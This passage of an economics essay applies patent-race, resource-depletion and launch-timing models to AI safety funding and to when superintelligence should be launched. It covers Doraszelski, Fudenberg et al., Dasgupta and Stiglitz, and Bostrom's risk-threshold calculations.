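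Loury's warning about too many entrants also does not apply to a funder who coordinates several safety teams, because that problem comes from firms reducing each other's chances of winning. If returns diminish from the first dollar and the teams' chances are independent, splitting the money helps. Under the square-root rule, one team with four units of funding has a hazard of 10 percent a year, while four teams with one unit each have a combined hazard of 20 percent. Against an AGI hazard of 10 percent, splitting the money raises the chance that safety comes first from one half to two thirds. The gain shrinks if all four teams try the same approach and fail for the same reason, or if a team needs a minimum size to do useful work.

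The winner-take-all model fits AI developers more closely, but not exactly. A laboratory that comes second may still sell a similar product, which raises the loser's payoff and weakens the pressure to hurry. The models also leave out the chance that the winning system harms everyone, including the firms that lost. To the extent that the models fit, the excess effort brings the deadline for safety research forward. Suppose two AI developers behaved like the firms in Doraszelski's winner-take-all example, and safety research succeeded at a rate of 5 percent a year. The chance that it succeeded before either developer did would be 13 percent in the race and 23 percent under the developers' joint plan.

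Doraszelski's remedy is to narrow the gap between winning and losing. In the example, if the loser still gets nothing, cutting the winner's reward to about half of the invention's value slows the race to the best joint speed. Each extra dollar for the loser then allows about 63 cents more for the winner without changing that speed. An agreement among AI developers to license a breakthrough to each other would also narrow the gap, and a generous one could turn the race into a waiting game. That would be a failure for patent law, which exists to speed up invention, but not for a safety funder who wants more time before AGI.

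## Patent races in which past work builds a lead

If past research raises a firm's chance of success, one firm can be ahead of another, and the firm behind must decide whether to continue. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole found that a follower may quit even if it is almost level with the leader.

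### Why a follower quits

In their simplest model, a firm either does research at a fixed cost per year or does none, and its hazard rate of success rises with the time it has spent on research. The first firm to succeed gets the whole prize, and a firm that stops can't come back. One firm on its own would make a profit, but two firms that both raced to the end would each lose money on average.

Suppose each year of research adds about 1.6 percentage points to a firm's hazard rate (its yearly rate of success), research costs 8 percent of the prize a year, and firms don't discount the future. A lone firm takes ten years on average to succeed and makes an average profit of 20 percent of the prize. If two firms start together, one of them succeeds after about seven years on average, and each firm loses an average of 6.6 percent of the prize.

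If one firm starts a month early and both stay in the race, the late starter still wins 49.5 percent of the time. But after about nine and a half months, the leader has enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival that never quits, so it will not quit from then on. The follower, which needs another month and a half to reach the same position, expects a loss if it continues, so it drops out. Both firms can work this out in advance. The leader therefore has no reason to give up during the first nine months, and the follower never starts because it would be paying for a race that it will have to leave.

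Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this happens however small the head start is, and they call the result ε-preemption. The result depends on the race being unprofitable if both firms stay in. If research in the example cost 7 percent of the prize a year instead of 8, both firms would expect a small profit and stay. The result also depends on firms being unable to make binding promises, because a follower that could commit itself to staying in could drive the leader out.

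### How a follower can jump ahead

The leader wins so easily because it can be sure of keeping its lead. The follower has a reason to race if it might overtake the leader, which the paper calls leapfrogging. One way it can do this is by getting lucky in a race with several stages, such as a working concept followed by a patentable design.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100 that takes two stages of research to win. Each stage takes a firm five years on average and costs it 8 a year. The chance of finishing a stage doesn't depend on how long the firm has already worked on it, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of 48 from then on, compared with 27 if its rival is there too. If a firm is still in the first stage when its rival reaches the second, its 20 percent chance per year of gaining that 27 is worth 5.3 a year, less than the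 8 it would spend, so it quits. Until then both firms race, because whichever finishes the first stage sooner will have the second to itself. Each firm expects a profit of 3.6 at the start, but would expect to lose 3.3 if neither ever quit.

If experience also counts within the first stage, an early breakthrough may be worth more to the follower than a late one, because an early one makes the leader quit, while the leader may later have enough experience to stay in. Depending on the costs, the follower never starts, races until a breakthrough would no longer make the leader quit, or stays in unless the leader finishes the first stage early.

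A follower can also overtake if the leader is slow to notice the follower's progress. In another of the paper's models, firms choose each period between slow work and fast work, which covers twice the distance at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's progress only up to the previous period. Firms that are level near the finish both work fast, and a firm two or more steps behind quits. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes stays in. For example, if the leader needs one more step, the prize is worth five periods of fast work, and slow work costs 40 percent as much as fast work, then the leader works fast with a probability of 60 percent and the follower quits with a probability of 76 percent. Halving the delay halves the gap that a follower will try to close, and with no delay a follower always quits.

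### Who works harder

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which firms adjust their effort as they go and there is no uncertainty. After the opening moves, one firm usually proceeds as if it had no rival. Which firm does so depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research, as well as on its distance from the finish. Vickers also analyses a tug-of-war, in which progress is uncertain and the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. Firms compete hard only when they are nearly level. Once one has a lead, both cut their effort sharply, though neither stops.

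*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro 1985) divides the memoryless race of Lee and Wilde into two equally difficult stages. A firm works harder the more it would gain from its next success. The table shows the equilibrium when the discount rate is 5 percent, a success rate of 10 percent a year costs 1 percent of the prize a year, and returns follow the square-root rule.

| Position | Success rate per year in the current stage | Spending per year as a share of the prize |
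|---|---|---|
| Both firms in the first stage | 18% each | 3.1% each |
| One firm ahead: the leader | 23% | 5.5% |
| One firm ahead: the follower | 12% | 1.6% |
| Both firms in the second stage | 35% each | 12.1% each |

The leader outspends the follower because the leader's next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's only brings it level. If the follower catches up, both firms speed up, since the former leader's position has become less valuable and it has more to gain from finishing now. In this example, a firm that gets one stage ahead wins 83 percent of the time.

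Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both speed up if the race becomes level. Whether a firm speeds up on taking the lead depends on the costs, but it did in most of their simulations with an active follower. The firm that fell behind never worked harder than before in their simulations, although they show that this can happen.

Doraszelski gets the opposite ranking by letting past work add directly to the chance of success. In the examples, 20 percent of a firm's accumulated knowledge decays each year, and the race lasts three years on average. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending because that stock may still lead to a discovery, much as bacterial cultures already growing in a laboratory may produce a result without new ones. The follower spends more because its stock is smaller.

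The exception is knowledge with increasing returns, where each addition raises the hazard by more than the last. The follower then spends less than the leader early in the race and more later. The models therefore differ on whether past work makes new effort more worthwhile or partly replaces it. Doraszelski also finds that when a rival's knowledge grows, a firm with a large enough stock of knowledge spends more and a firm with a small stock spends less.

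### Evidence from disk drives and drug research

Disk drives are a common test case because makers compete on how much data fits on a given area of disk, which is easy to measure. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, after controlling for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many new firms were entering, perhaps because rivals' moves matter less in those cases. *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, a study of the industry from 1965 to 1998, also found that leaders were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms just behind them. Firms at the back survived longer than they would in a winner-take-all race.

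These results look like Doraszelski's case of a follower that works harder, but they have another explanation. *Is AI like disk drives?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a leader with a better drive mostly keeps customers it already has, while a trailing firm can take customers from all its rivals. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured this effect for drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had lower innovation costs than newcomers and strong reasons to pre-empt them, yet they innovated later. Their reluctance to compete with their own older products explained at least 51 percent of the gap in timing.

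*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models races over successive product generations and tests the model on drives from 1977 to 1997. According to the paper, leadership persists in mature generations. A drive maker can lose one generation and win the next, so none of these studies tests whether a follower quits a race for a single prize.

Drug research is closer to the textbook patent race. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson used confidential records from ten large companies to ask whether firms respond to each other's spending. Cockburn describes the study in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999). The five American and five European companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, and the data covered 20 years of spending on narrowly defined programmes, such as one class of blood pressure drugs.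 To detect the start of a race, the researchers tracked the 100 most cited life science papers of each year.

A programme's spending in the previous year was almost the only thing that predicted its current spending. Once the researchers allowed for scientific news that reached every firm, rivals' spending was at most weakly related to a firm's own. The researchers also tested whether one firm's discoveries left fewer for the others, and found the reverse. A company whose rivals' output of important patents per research dollar was 10 percent above average was itself about 2 percent more productive than average.

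The weak correlations count against the idea that drug firms match each other's spending dollar for dollar, but they don't show that the firms ignore each other. Cockburn points out that a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast rival may sensibly give up, so pre-emption could also produce weak correlations. The sample is small, and the study covers drug discovery but not clinical development.

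### The 2026 laboratory race

Laboratory experimenters can set the prize and observe each player's position exactly. In 2002, Daniel Zizzo published a repeated patent race experiment with uncertain progress. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a choice between safety and speed.

The analysis covers the decisions of 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split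 the points.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the participant's group. A loser faced no setback.

The researchers preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe in 56 percent of decisions in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and in 64 percent of decisions in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

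The finding in the paper's title comes from later exploratory analyses. The strongest predictor of choosing Unsafe was the opponent's last move. With other factors held equal, the odds were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but this result is much less secure. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead went with 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048), but this estimate was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out each participant's first move (p = 0.113). If the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a larger lead went with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

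The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners suffered setbacks, so a participant who was almost certain to lose could collect Unsafe's higher payment each round at little risk. AI developers who fall behind may not be so protected from their own accidents.

Every participant faced one rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. Races were short, stakes were small, and a setback never hurt the opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han list most of these limits. They add that their estimates are associations between one round and the next and do not show what caused a choice.

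### Does a clear lead buy time for safety?

*Is AI like disk drives?* contrasts a neck-and-neck AI race with one in which the leader has the time and money to pay an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. A reply suggests treating races with small gaps as neck-and-neck and those with larger gaps as something like a monopoly, but adds that the boundary is hard to place.

In the table's example, the discovery takes 1.4 years on average once both firms are in the second stage. It takes 3.3 years if one firm is a stage ahead, partly because only the leader is then one step from the end, and 5.6 years if the follower quits and leaves the leader alone in the second stage. In these three cases, safety research with a success rate of 5 percent a year has chances of 7, 14 and 22 percent, respectively, of finishing before the discovery.

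Most of the gain therefore comes from slowing or removing the follower rather than from a change in the leader's motives. In Doraszelski's model, the leader slows down but the follower works harder, so the leader gains less time from its lead. The models also give the leader no reason to spend the extra time on safety. A lone firm slows down because rushing is expensive, and it keeps the savings as profit unless it expects to pay for the harm an unsafe system would do.

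Pre-emption is also less likely if the prize is very large. A follower drops out only if it expects to lose money by racing to the end, and several companies might expect to profit from AGI even with a poor chance of being first.

A patent race leader also keeps what it has learned, whereas an AI developer's rivals can study its published work and products, hire its staff or steal the model itself. Cockburn and Henderson found that drug companies do better when their rivals do better, which suggests that knowledge leaks even in an industry that relies on patents. A developer that can copy the leader cheaply has little reason to quit. A leader that hides its progress no longer deters rivals by being ahead, and it may not know how far ahead it is if they hide theirs.

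Even a large and visible lead may not make the race safe, because followers can change their methods. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016), firms choose between a standard way of innovating and a "crazy" one that is less likely to work. Catching up by the standard method gets more expensive as the gap grows, while the cost of the crazy method stays the same, so a follower that is far enough behind switches to the crazy method. A firm that gambles and fails in a patent race loses only its own money, but an AI developer that saves time by skipping safety tests could harm everyone. In the table's example, the follower comes first about one time in six, and it might also cause an accident without taking the lead.

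### Why early safety work can be worth more

Accumulated knowledge affects when a safety team's work is most valuable, even though the team has no patent to lose. If results stay useful, a year of work raises the chance of success in that year and every later year before AGI.

Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly ten years, and each year of safety research permanently adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard of solving the problem. Work in the first year adds 9.5 points to the total hazard accumulated by the deadline, while work in the last year adds 0.5. A funder who assumed research was memoryless would treat the two years as equally productive and could start far too late.

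The case for moving work earlier depends on the AGI forecast. If AGI has a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, the expected wait is always ten years, so a result has the same expected time to be useful whenever it appears before AGI. Building on past results then makes research more valuable than the memoryless model implies, but a year's delay still reduces that value by about a tenth, as it does in the memoryless model. The case is stronger if the hazard is expected to rise, because later results will have less time to be useful.

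Safety knowledge may also go out of date. With Doraszelski's decay rate of 20 percent a year and a 10 percent annual hazard of AGI, a result provides the equivalent of 3.3 years of full value on average, compared with ten years if it did not decay. Work tied to the design of one current AI system might lose value faster, while a general method for testing systems might last longer.

A project can start early without spending most of its money early. Grossman and Shapiro report that a firm with no rivals and a positive discount rate raises its effort each time it completes a stage. An AGI hazard works like a higher discount rate, so a funder of a staged safety project has the same reason to begin modestly and spend more after each completed stage.

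The value of past work is clearest if AGI is near. In the first section's example, a memoryless safety programme that would take 20 years on average finished before AGI one third of the time. If the programme's hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with experience, with the same 20-year average, a new programme finishes first only 21 percent of the time, because its hazard is low in the early years. A programme with five years of work behind it finishes first 30 percent of the time. A funder who suddenly expects AGI sooner therefore has reason to favour teams that already have useful results over new ones, but such teams exist only if someone funded them earlier.

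## Using up a resource before a substitute is invented

A safety team spends down its money as it builds knowledge. Economists have studied the same problem with oil. In *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal considered a society that depends on a fixed stock of a resource until someone invents a substitute at an unknown date. Using the stock too fast may leave the society with almost nothing during a long wait, while using it too slowly means going without oil for years to keep a reserve that the invention will make less valuable.

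### The value of leftovers

Let u′ be the marginal utility of the resource, the benefit of using one more unit today. Let W′ be the value of having one more unit left when the substitute is invented. The discount rate is r and the hazard rate of the invention is h.

Suppose the society saves a unit for a short time dt instead of using it now. With probability h × dt, the invention arrives in the meantime and the unit is worth W′. Otherwise it is worth the marginal utility at that later time, u′ + du′. On the best path, the society cannot gain by moving a unit from one moment to the next, so the expected value of the saved unit must exceed u′ by exactly the discount for the wait:

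h dt × W′ + (1 − h dt) × (u′ + du′) = (1 + r dt) × u′

Leaving out the negligible product of dt and du′, this becomes

du′/dt = (r + h)u′ − hW′

Marginal utility rises as use falls, so the equation gives how fast the society should cut back. If leftovers are worthless, W′ is zero and marginal utility grows at r + h. The hazard then works like a higher discount rate, as it does for Yaari's consumer, whose savings are useless after death. If leftovers keep their full value, W′ equals u′, the two hazard terms cancel, and marginal utility grows at r, as if no invention were possible.

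With log utility, marginal utility is one divided by the amount used, so a 1 percent increase in use brings the same benefit whatever the starting level. If r is 2 percent and h is 10 percent, a society whose leftover stock will be worthless after the invention should use 12 percent of the remaining stock each year. A society whose leftover stock will keep its full value should use 2 percent. After ten years without an invention, the first has 30 percent of its stock left and the second has 82 percent.

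### What leftover oil is worth

Dasgupta and Heal discussed the case in which the invention makes any leftover resource worthless. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, worked out what happens if the substitute does the same job as oil but costs a known amount to produce, while oil costs nothing to extract. Oil owners can then always undercut the substitute, so nobody uses it until the oil is gone. The oil price drops below the cost of the substitute on the day of the invention. It then rises at the discount rate and reaches that cost just as the oil runs out.

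Oil left over when the substitute is invented is still worth something, but less than before, so the marginal utility of oil grows at a rate between r, the discount rate, and r + h, where h is the hazard rate of the invention. Dasgupta and Stiglitz conclude that the whole hazard rate can be added to the discount rate only if the leftover oil is worth almost nothing.

With log utility, the example has an exact solution. Measure the stock S in years' supplies, where one year's supply is what the society would use in a year at the substitute's price. After the invention, it uses 1 + rS a year until the oil runs out. Before the invention, it uses

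1 + rS − (1 + rS)^(−h/r)

With ten years' supply left, the society uses 0.8 of a year's supply per year. If the invention then arrives, use jumps to 1.2 and the price falls by a third. Before the invention, the society behaves as if its discount rate were 5.3 percent. That rate is 2.2 percent with fifty years' supply left and 10.9 percent with one, because scarcer oil loses more of its value when the invention arrives.

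The expectation of an invention can thus cause a resource to run out. Dasgupta and Stiglitz apply this idea to sixteenth-century England, where coal replaced wood as a fuel after people had cut down much of the forest. They question the usual explanation, that the shortage of timber led to better coal mining, and suggest that better mining, or the knowledge that it was coming, may have made it sensible to use up the timber.

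### Does an unknown date call for more caution?

Dasgupta and Stiglitz show that when the date of an invention is unknown, no single date gives the right plan, though planners often use their best guess. A society that knows when the invention will come should plan to run out of oil on a definite day, while one that doesn't know should always keep some in reserve. They also compare the first steps of the two plans when the known date equals the average of the unknown one. The table makes this comparison for the example, with a known wait of ten years and a constant hazard of 10 percent a year.

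| Stock at the start, in years' supplies | Share used per year at first, known date | Share used per year at first, unknown date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 3.9% |

If the stock is large, the society should use it more slowly when the invention date is unknown than when it is known. An early invention brings little benefit, since it would sit unused while the oil lasts, but a late one could leave the society short. If the stock is small, the society should use it slightly faster than it would with a known date. It already uses little, so cutting back further hurts a lot, and an early invention would take away most of the value of any oil it had saved. This result surprised Dasgupta and Stiglitz, who had expected scarcity to call for more care. In the example, the switch from faster to slower use comes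 at a stock of about 1.75 years' supply.

The result for small stocks holds only if demand falls enough as the price rises. In the example, demand must fall by at least about 0.9 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, and under log utility it falls by exactly 1 percent. If demand falls by less than about 0.9 percent, for example because people need the resource to survive, uncertainty is a reason for more caution even when the stock is very small.

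Dasgupta and Stiglitz warn that the mean may not be the right date for the comparison and mention the median as an alternative. Using the median reverses the example's result for small stocks. The median wait is just under seven years, and a society that knew the substitute would arrive in seven years would at first use about 15 percent of a small stock each year. If it didn't know the date, it would never use more than 12 percent. Forecasters often give a median date for AGI. A safety fund that treated that date as certain would spend too fast at first, and when it ran out there would be an even chance that AGI had still not arrived.

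### When to start research on a substitute

In these calculations, the society does nothing to bring the invention closer. *Optimal exhaustible resource depletion with endogenous technical change* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1978) let the society choose how much research to do. Economists still use this approach. *Endogenous directed technical change for energy transition*, by Ben Zaied, Mattoussi and Marra, models a fossil-fuel economy in which research spending raises the probability of a breakthrough.

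The simplest version has a single large payment. In Hung and Quyen (1994), *R & D Timing, Innovation and Resource Depletion Under Uncertainty*, a society pays a sum K once, and the invention may then arrive at some uncertain later date. The society has to decide when to pay. Putting off the payment for a year saves a year's interest on K, but it also gives up a year's chance of the invention. The society should therefore start when

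h × (W − V) = r × K

where W is the value of the remaining stock if the invention already exists, and V is its value if research is under way but has not yet succeeded. The gap between them grows as the oil runs out. In the log example, having the invention today is worth 1.2 years' spending on the substitute if there is twenty years' supply left, and 6.9 years' spending if there is five. The society should wait while oil is plentiful and begin research once the stock has fallen far enough, and the more research costs, the longer it should wait.

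The next table compares two kinds of research for a society with twenty years' supply of the resource. One succeeds exactly ten years after the payment, and the other succeeds at a constant hazard of 10 percent a year.

| Cost of research, in years' spending on the substitute | Best start if research takes exactly ten years | Best start if it takes ten years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | in 8.6 years | now |
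| 20 | in 15.1 years | in 13.5 years |
| 50 | in 32.9 years | in 36.1 years |

In this example, uncertainty is a reason to start research sooner if research is cheap, but not if it is expensive. Hung and Quyen (1993) reached a similar conclusion under fairly general assumptions in *On Research-and-Development Timing Under Uncertainty*. They found that, for a considerable range of research costs, uncertainty may delay the start of research and speed up the use of the resource. The conventional view, that uncertainty calls for earlier research and slower use, holds only for another range of costs. The example reproduces the delay but not the faster use, since the society uses its oil more slowly under uncertainty in all three rows.

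The case for waiting is weaker if research brings benefits gradually. Tsur and Zemel (2003), in *Optimal transition to backstop substitutes for nonrenewable resources*, assume that research steadily lowers the cost of the substitute. If society starts with little knowledge and research is worth doing at all, it should begin research at once at the highest feasible rate and slow down later. They contrast this with earlier studies, which typically recommended increasing research and then reducing it, possibly after a delay. *Overcoming Natural Resource Constraints Through R&D* has a related rule based on the product of know-how and the remaining stock. If the discount rate is not too high, society should do research at the maximum rate when this product is below a critical level. Starting from that level, it can keep consumption constant by replacing the resource with knowledge.

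A general method for checking whether an AI system is safe might come as a single breakthrough, but much safety research produces partial results that are useful by themselves. To the extent that partial results help, Tsur and Zemel's advice to start at once is the better guide.

### What safety money is worth on the day AGI arrives

For a safety funder, the stock is the budget, the invention is AGI, and W′ is the value of one more unspent dollar when AGI arrives. Unlike oil, safety research is useful only once AGI exists. If the hazard rate is constant, this wait lowers the value of every result by the same factor, so the spending rule doesn't change.

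The leftover money might be worthless because AGI has killed everyone who could spend it, or because AGI has turned out to be safe without further work and there may be nothing left for a safety fund to buy. The funder should spend at the same rate in both cases, since the rule depends on the value of an extra dollar and not on whether the outcome is good or bad.

Leftover money may also be very valuable. Gan's model, in which safety research still lowers the risk during takeoff, is one reason to think so. Suppose that AGI leaves the fund one last year in which to spend whatever remains, and that the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of spending. If the last year matters as much as w ordinary years, the fund should spend a share

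(r + h)/(1 + hw)

of its remaining budget each year until AGI arrives. At the same rates as before, this is 12 percent if the last year is worth nothing and 10.9 percent if it is worth one ordinary year. It falls to 6 percent if the last year is worth ten ordinary years and to 2 percent if it is worth fifty.

A fund that ignored the last year would therefore make a small mistake if that year was ordinary, but would spend twice as fast as it should if the year was worth ten ordinary ones. The estimate of w has to allow for limits on what money can buy during takeoff. AI laboratories may need all their computing power and sell none to an outside fund, and there may be no time to hire people. If the fund can't buy research in those months, its money is worth little then, however urgent the research is.

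The best spending rate also depends on the assumption that research output grows with the logarithm of spending. If output instead grows with the square root of spending, as in earlier sections, and leftover money is worthless, the fund should spend 24 percent of its budget a year rather than 12. Returns diminish more slowly in this case, so the fund loses less by concentrating its spending in the early years.

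In the oil model, the invention always lowers the value of the remaining stock, so the society never uses oil more slowly than it would if it expected no invention. But an extra dollar of safety money can be worth more after AGI than before. In the example, this happens if w is above fifty, and the fund should then spend less than 2 percent a year. w could be that high if AI systems can do safety research themselves, so that a dollar buys far more of it than it does today.

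### Researchers' time cannot stay in the ground

The leftover-value rule assumes that the society can save a unit of the resource for a later year. This is true of oil, which can be left in the ground, but not of a safety researcher's time. A fund can save money instead, but whether it can turn that money into research later depends on how many capable people are available then.

Under the 12 percent plan, if AGI has not arrived after five years, yearly spending has fallen to 55 percent of its starting level, and a fund that mostly pays salaries has had to let go of almost half its staff. Oil producers in the model can cut output and raise it again at no cost, but a safety team that breaks up may lose skills and shared knowledge that would take time to rebuild even with new funding.

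Saving for a last year of heavy spending works less well if only a few hundred people can do the work, because a tenfold increase in the budget will then mostly raise their pay. Training more people is the nearest equivalent to storage, because it turns money today into research time later. However, some trainees will leave the field, and AI may be able to do the work of others by the time they are needed.

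These limits are a reason to keep the budget steadier than is optimal in the oil model. They are also a reason for a fund with large reserves to spend on people well before it expects the most important work to begin.

### When the discovery is the danger

In the resource models, the invention is beneficial (W is larger than V), so a society should pay to bring it forward. It should increase its research until the extra hazard from the last dollar, multiplied by W − V, equals one dollar. If AGI is likely to cause a catastrophe, W is smaller than V, and the same calculation favors paying for delay. A safety funder could then use Kamien and Schwartz's resource model with the sign of W − V reversed.

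A funder needs W′ to decide how fast to spend the budget, and W − V to decide whether to spend any of it on changing the date AGI arrives. A funder who expects AGI to go well and one who expects it to kill everyone may agree that leftover money will be worthless, and therefore spend at the same rate, but they would disagree about whether to support a campaign to slow AI development.

Some resource models allow for inventions that turn out badly. In *On Backstops and Boomerangs*, a technology that replaces a polluting one may create a new pollution problem, so a society may have to do research more than once. The best research programme runs one project at a time and eventually stops. The model fits AI systems whose faults show up after release and can be fixed in the next version, but not a system that causes a fatal catastrophe, because no second project would follow.

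In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, society can also leave the substitute unused for as long as the oil lasts, so inventing it too early costs only the money spent on research too soon. An AI laboratory could likewise hold back a finished system while safety work continued, but the laboratory would make that decision, not the people who fund the safety work.

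## Choosing when to launch an invention that gets safer with time

A laboratory that has built a new system has to decide when to release it. In *Optimal timing of innovations*, Barzel (1968) studied that decision for ordinary inventions, which cost money to launch and become more useful as their market grows. Launching early ties up money while the benefit is small, but waiting too long gives up years of a larger benefit.

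Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), explains Barzel's model with farmland. The labour and equipment for one farm produce 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would produce less than that today, but the Western figure rises by 10 every year. A planner moves them in the year when the West catches up. For an invention with a one-off cost of K and an interest rate of r, the same condition is

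B(t) = r × K

where B(t) is the yearly benefit at date t. Waiting another year saves the interest on K and loses B(t), so the planner launches when the two are equal.

Farming starts earlier if the first farmer to occupy the plot gets to keep it. Someone will go a year before the planner's date, losing 10 that year in return for all the later gains, and someone else will go a year before that. At a 10 percent discount rate, this continues until the plot is taken ten years early, when the early losses exactly cancel the later gains and competition has used up the whole value of the new land. With steady growth, the head start is always 1/r years, where r is the discount rate, so it would be twenty years at 5 percent.

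Haddock's remedy for land is for the government to auction the title. The winner has paid for the surplus and has no reason to hurry. The government cannot auction an invention that nobody has thought of yet, so Haddock favours patents that expire, since a smaller prize gives inventors less reason to rush. Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, argued that patents could serve the same purpose as an auction, and serve it better.

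### When the launch can fail

Suppose that launching an AI system causes a catastrophe with probability p, and that safety progress lowers p at a rate of c a year. Waiting also has a cost, d, which is the share of the launch's value lost each year. For example, d could be the yearly chance that some other disaster ends civilisation first. Compared with a launch today that is certain to succeed, a launch at date t is worth

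e^(−dt) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer loses value at the rate d × (1 − p) and gains it at the rate c × p. The planner should launch when these are equal, which gives

p = d/(d + c)

If c is 10 percent, the acceptable risk is about 1 percent when the loss from waiting is 0.1 percent a year, and about 9 percent when the loss is 1 percent a year.

This rule comes from a model Binder published in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a tradeoff between state risk, which builds up while the world waits, and transition risk, which comes with the launch. The table applies the rule to a system with a 50 percent chance of failing if launched today and a loss of 1 percent for each year of waiting.

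| Yearly rate of safety progress (c) | Acceptable risk at launch | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 50% |
| 2% | 33% | 20 years | 54% |
| 5% | 17% | 22 years | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 20% | 5% | 12 years | 85% |

The optimal delay before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it improves quickly, the invention is soon safe enough to launch.

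Today's risk affects how long the planner waits but not the risk at launch. If c is 10 percent and a safety breakthrough halves the risk overnight, the planner launches seven years earlier, at the same 9 percent risk, and the overall chance of success rises from 77 to 82 percent. If the launch date were fixed, the breakthrough would halve the risk at launch but raise the overall chance of success only to 80 percent. A planner who can move the date therefore gains more from safety research, but the gain comes from launching earlier.

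This is less reassuring if the person deciding has a higher d than everyone else. A government that fears a rival's attack might put its cost of waiting at 5 percent a year, and would then accept a risk of 33 percent. If the risk is now 40 percent, a new safety method that cuts it to 30 percent makes that government launch at once. Binder warned that spreading safety methods could raise the total danger in this way. But without the method the same government would launch less than two years later at 33 percent, so the method does harm only if something would have stopped the launch in the meantime.

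### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same trade-off to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He compares the decision to heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease. The disease corresponds to the world as it is now, in which about 170,000 people die every day.

The calculation counts only the remaining life of people who are alive today. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine stops ageing, and everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from then on, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now beats never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years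 of life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

Few people would launch at once if a short wait made the launch much safer, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall over time. The launch rule becomes

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + c)

where m₀ is today's death rate, 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 0.07 percent. The death rate takes the place of d. The small subtraction is there because a year of waiting is also a year of life for those who survive it.

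If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people now alive should accept a risk of 19 percent. Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The table covers a system that starts with a 50 percent risk.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years also count for less, at 3 percent a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
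| People are also averse to gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

The added assumptions move the launch date a few years earlier or later, and none brings the acceptable risk close to the 1 percent that a planner with a d of 0.1 percent would require.

#### Why the pause comes last

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Bostrom expects it to be moderate until AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study AGI itself, then faster once they can study it and use it to help them, and slower again as the easier problems are solved. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

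The result follows from the launch rule. Without risk aversion, the planner accepts a risk of about 3 percent while progress cuts the risk by 70 percent a year, about 12 percent when progress slows to 25 percent a year, and about 37 percent when it slows to 5 percent. A system that starts with a 50 percent risk is down to 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent a year later. Progress then slows to 5 percent a year, and because the risk is already below 37 percent, the planner launches, 1.3 years after the start. If the system starts with a 5 percent risk, the planner launches after only 3.6 months, because the risk is below 12 percent when progress slows to 25 percent a year.

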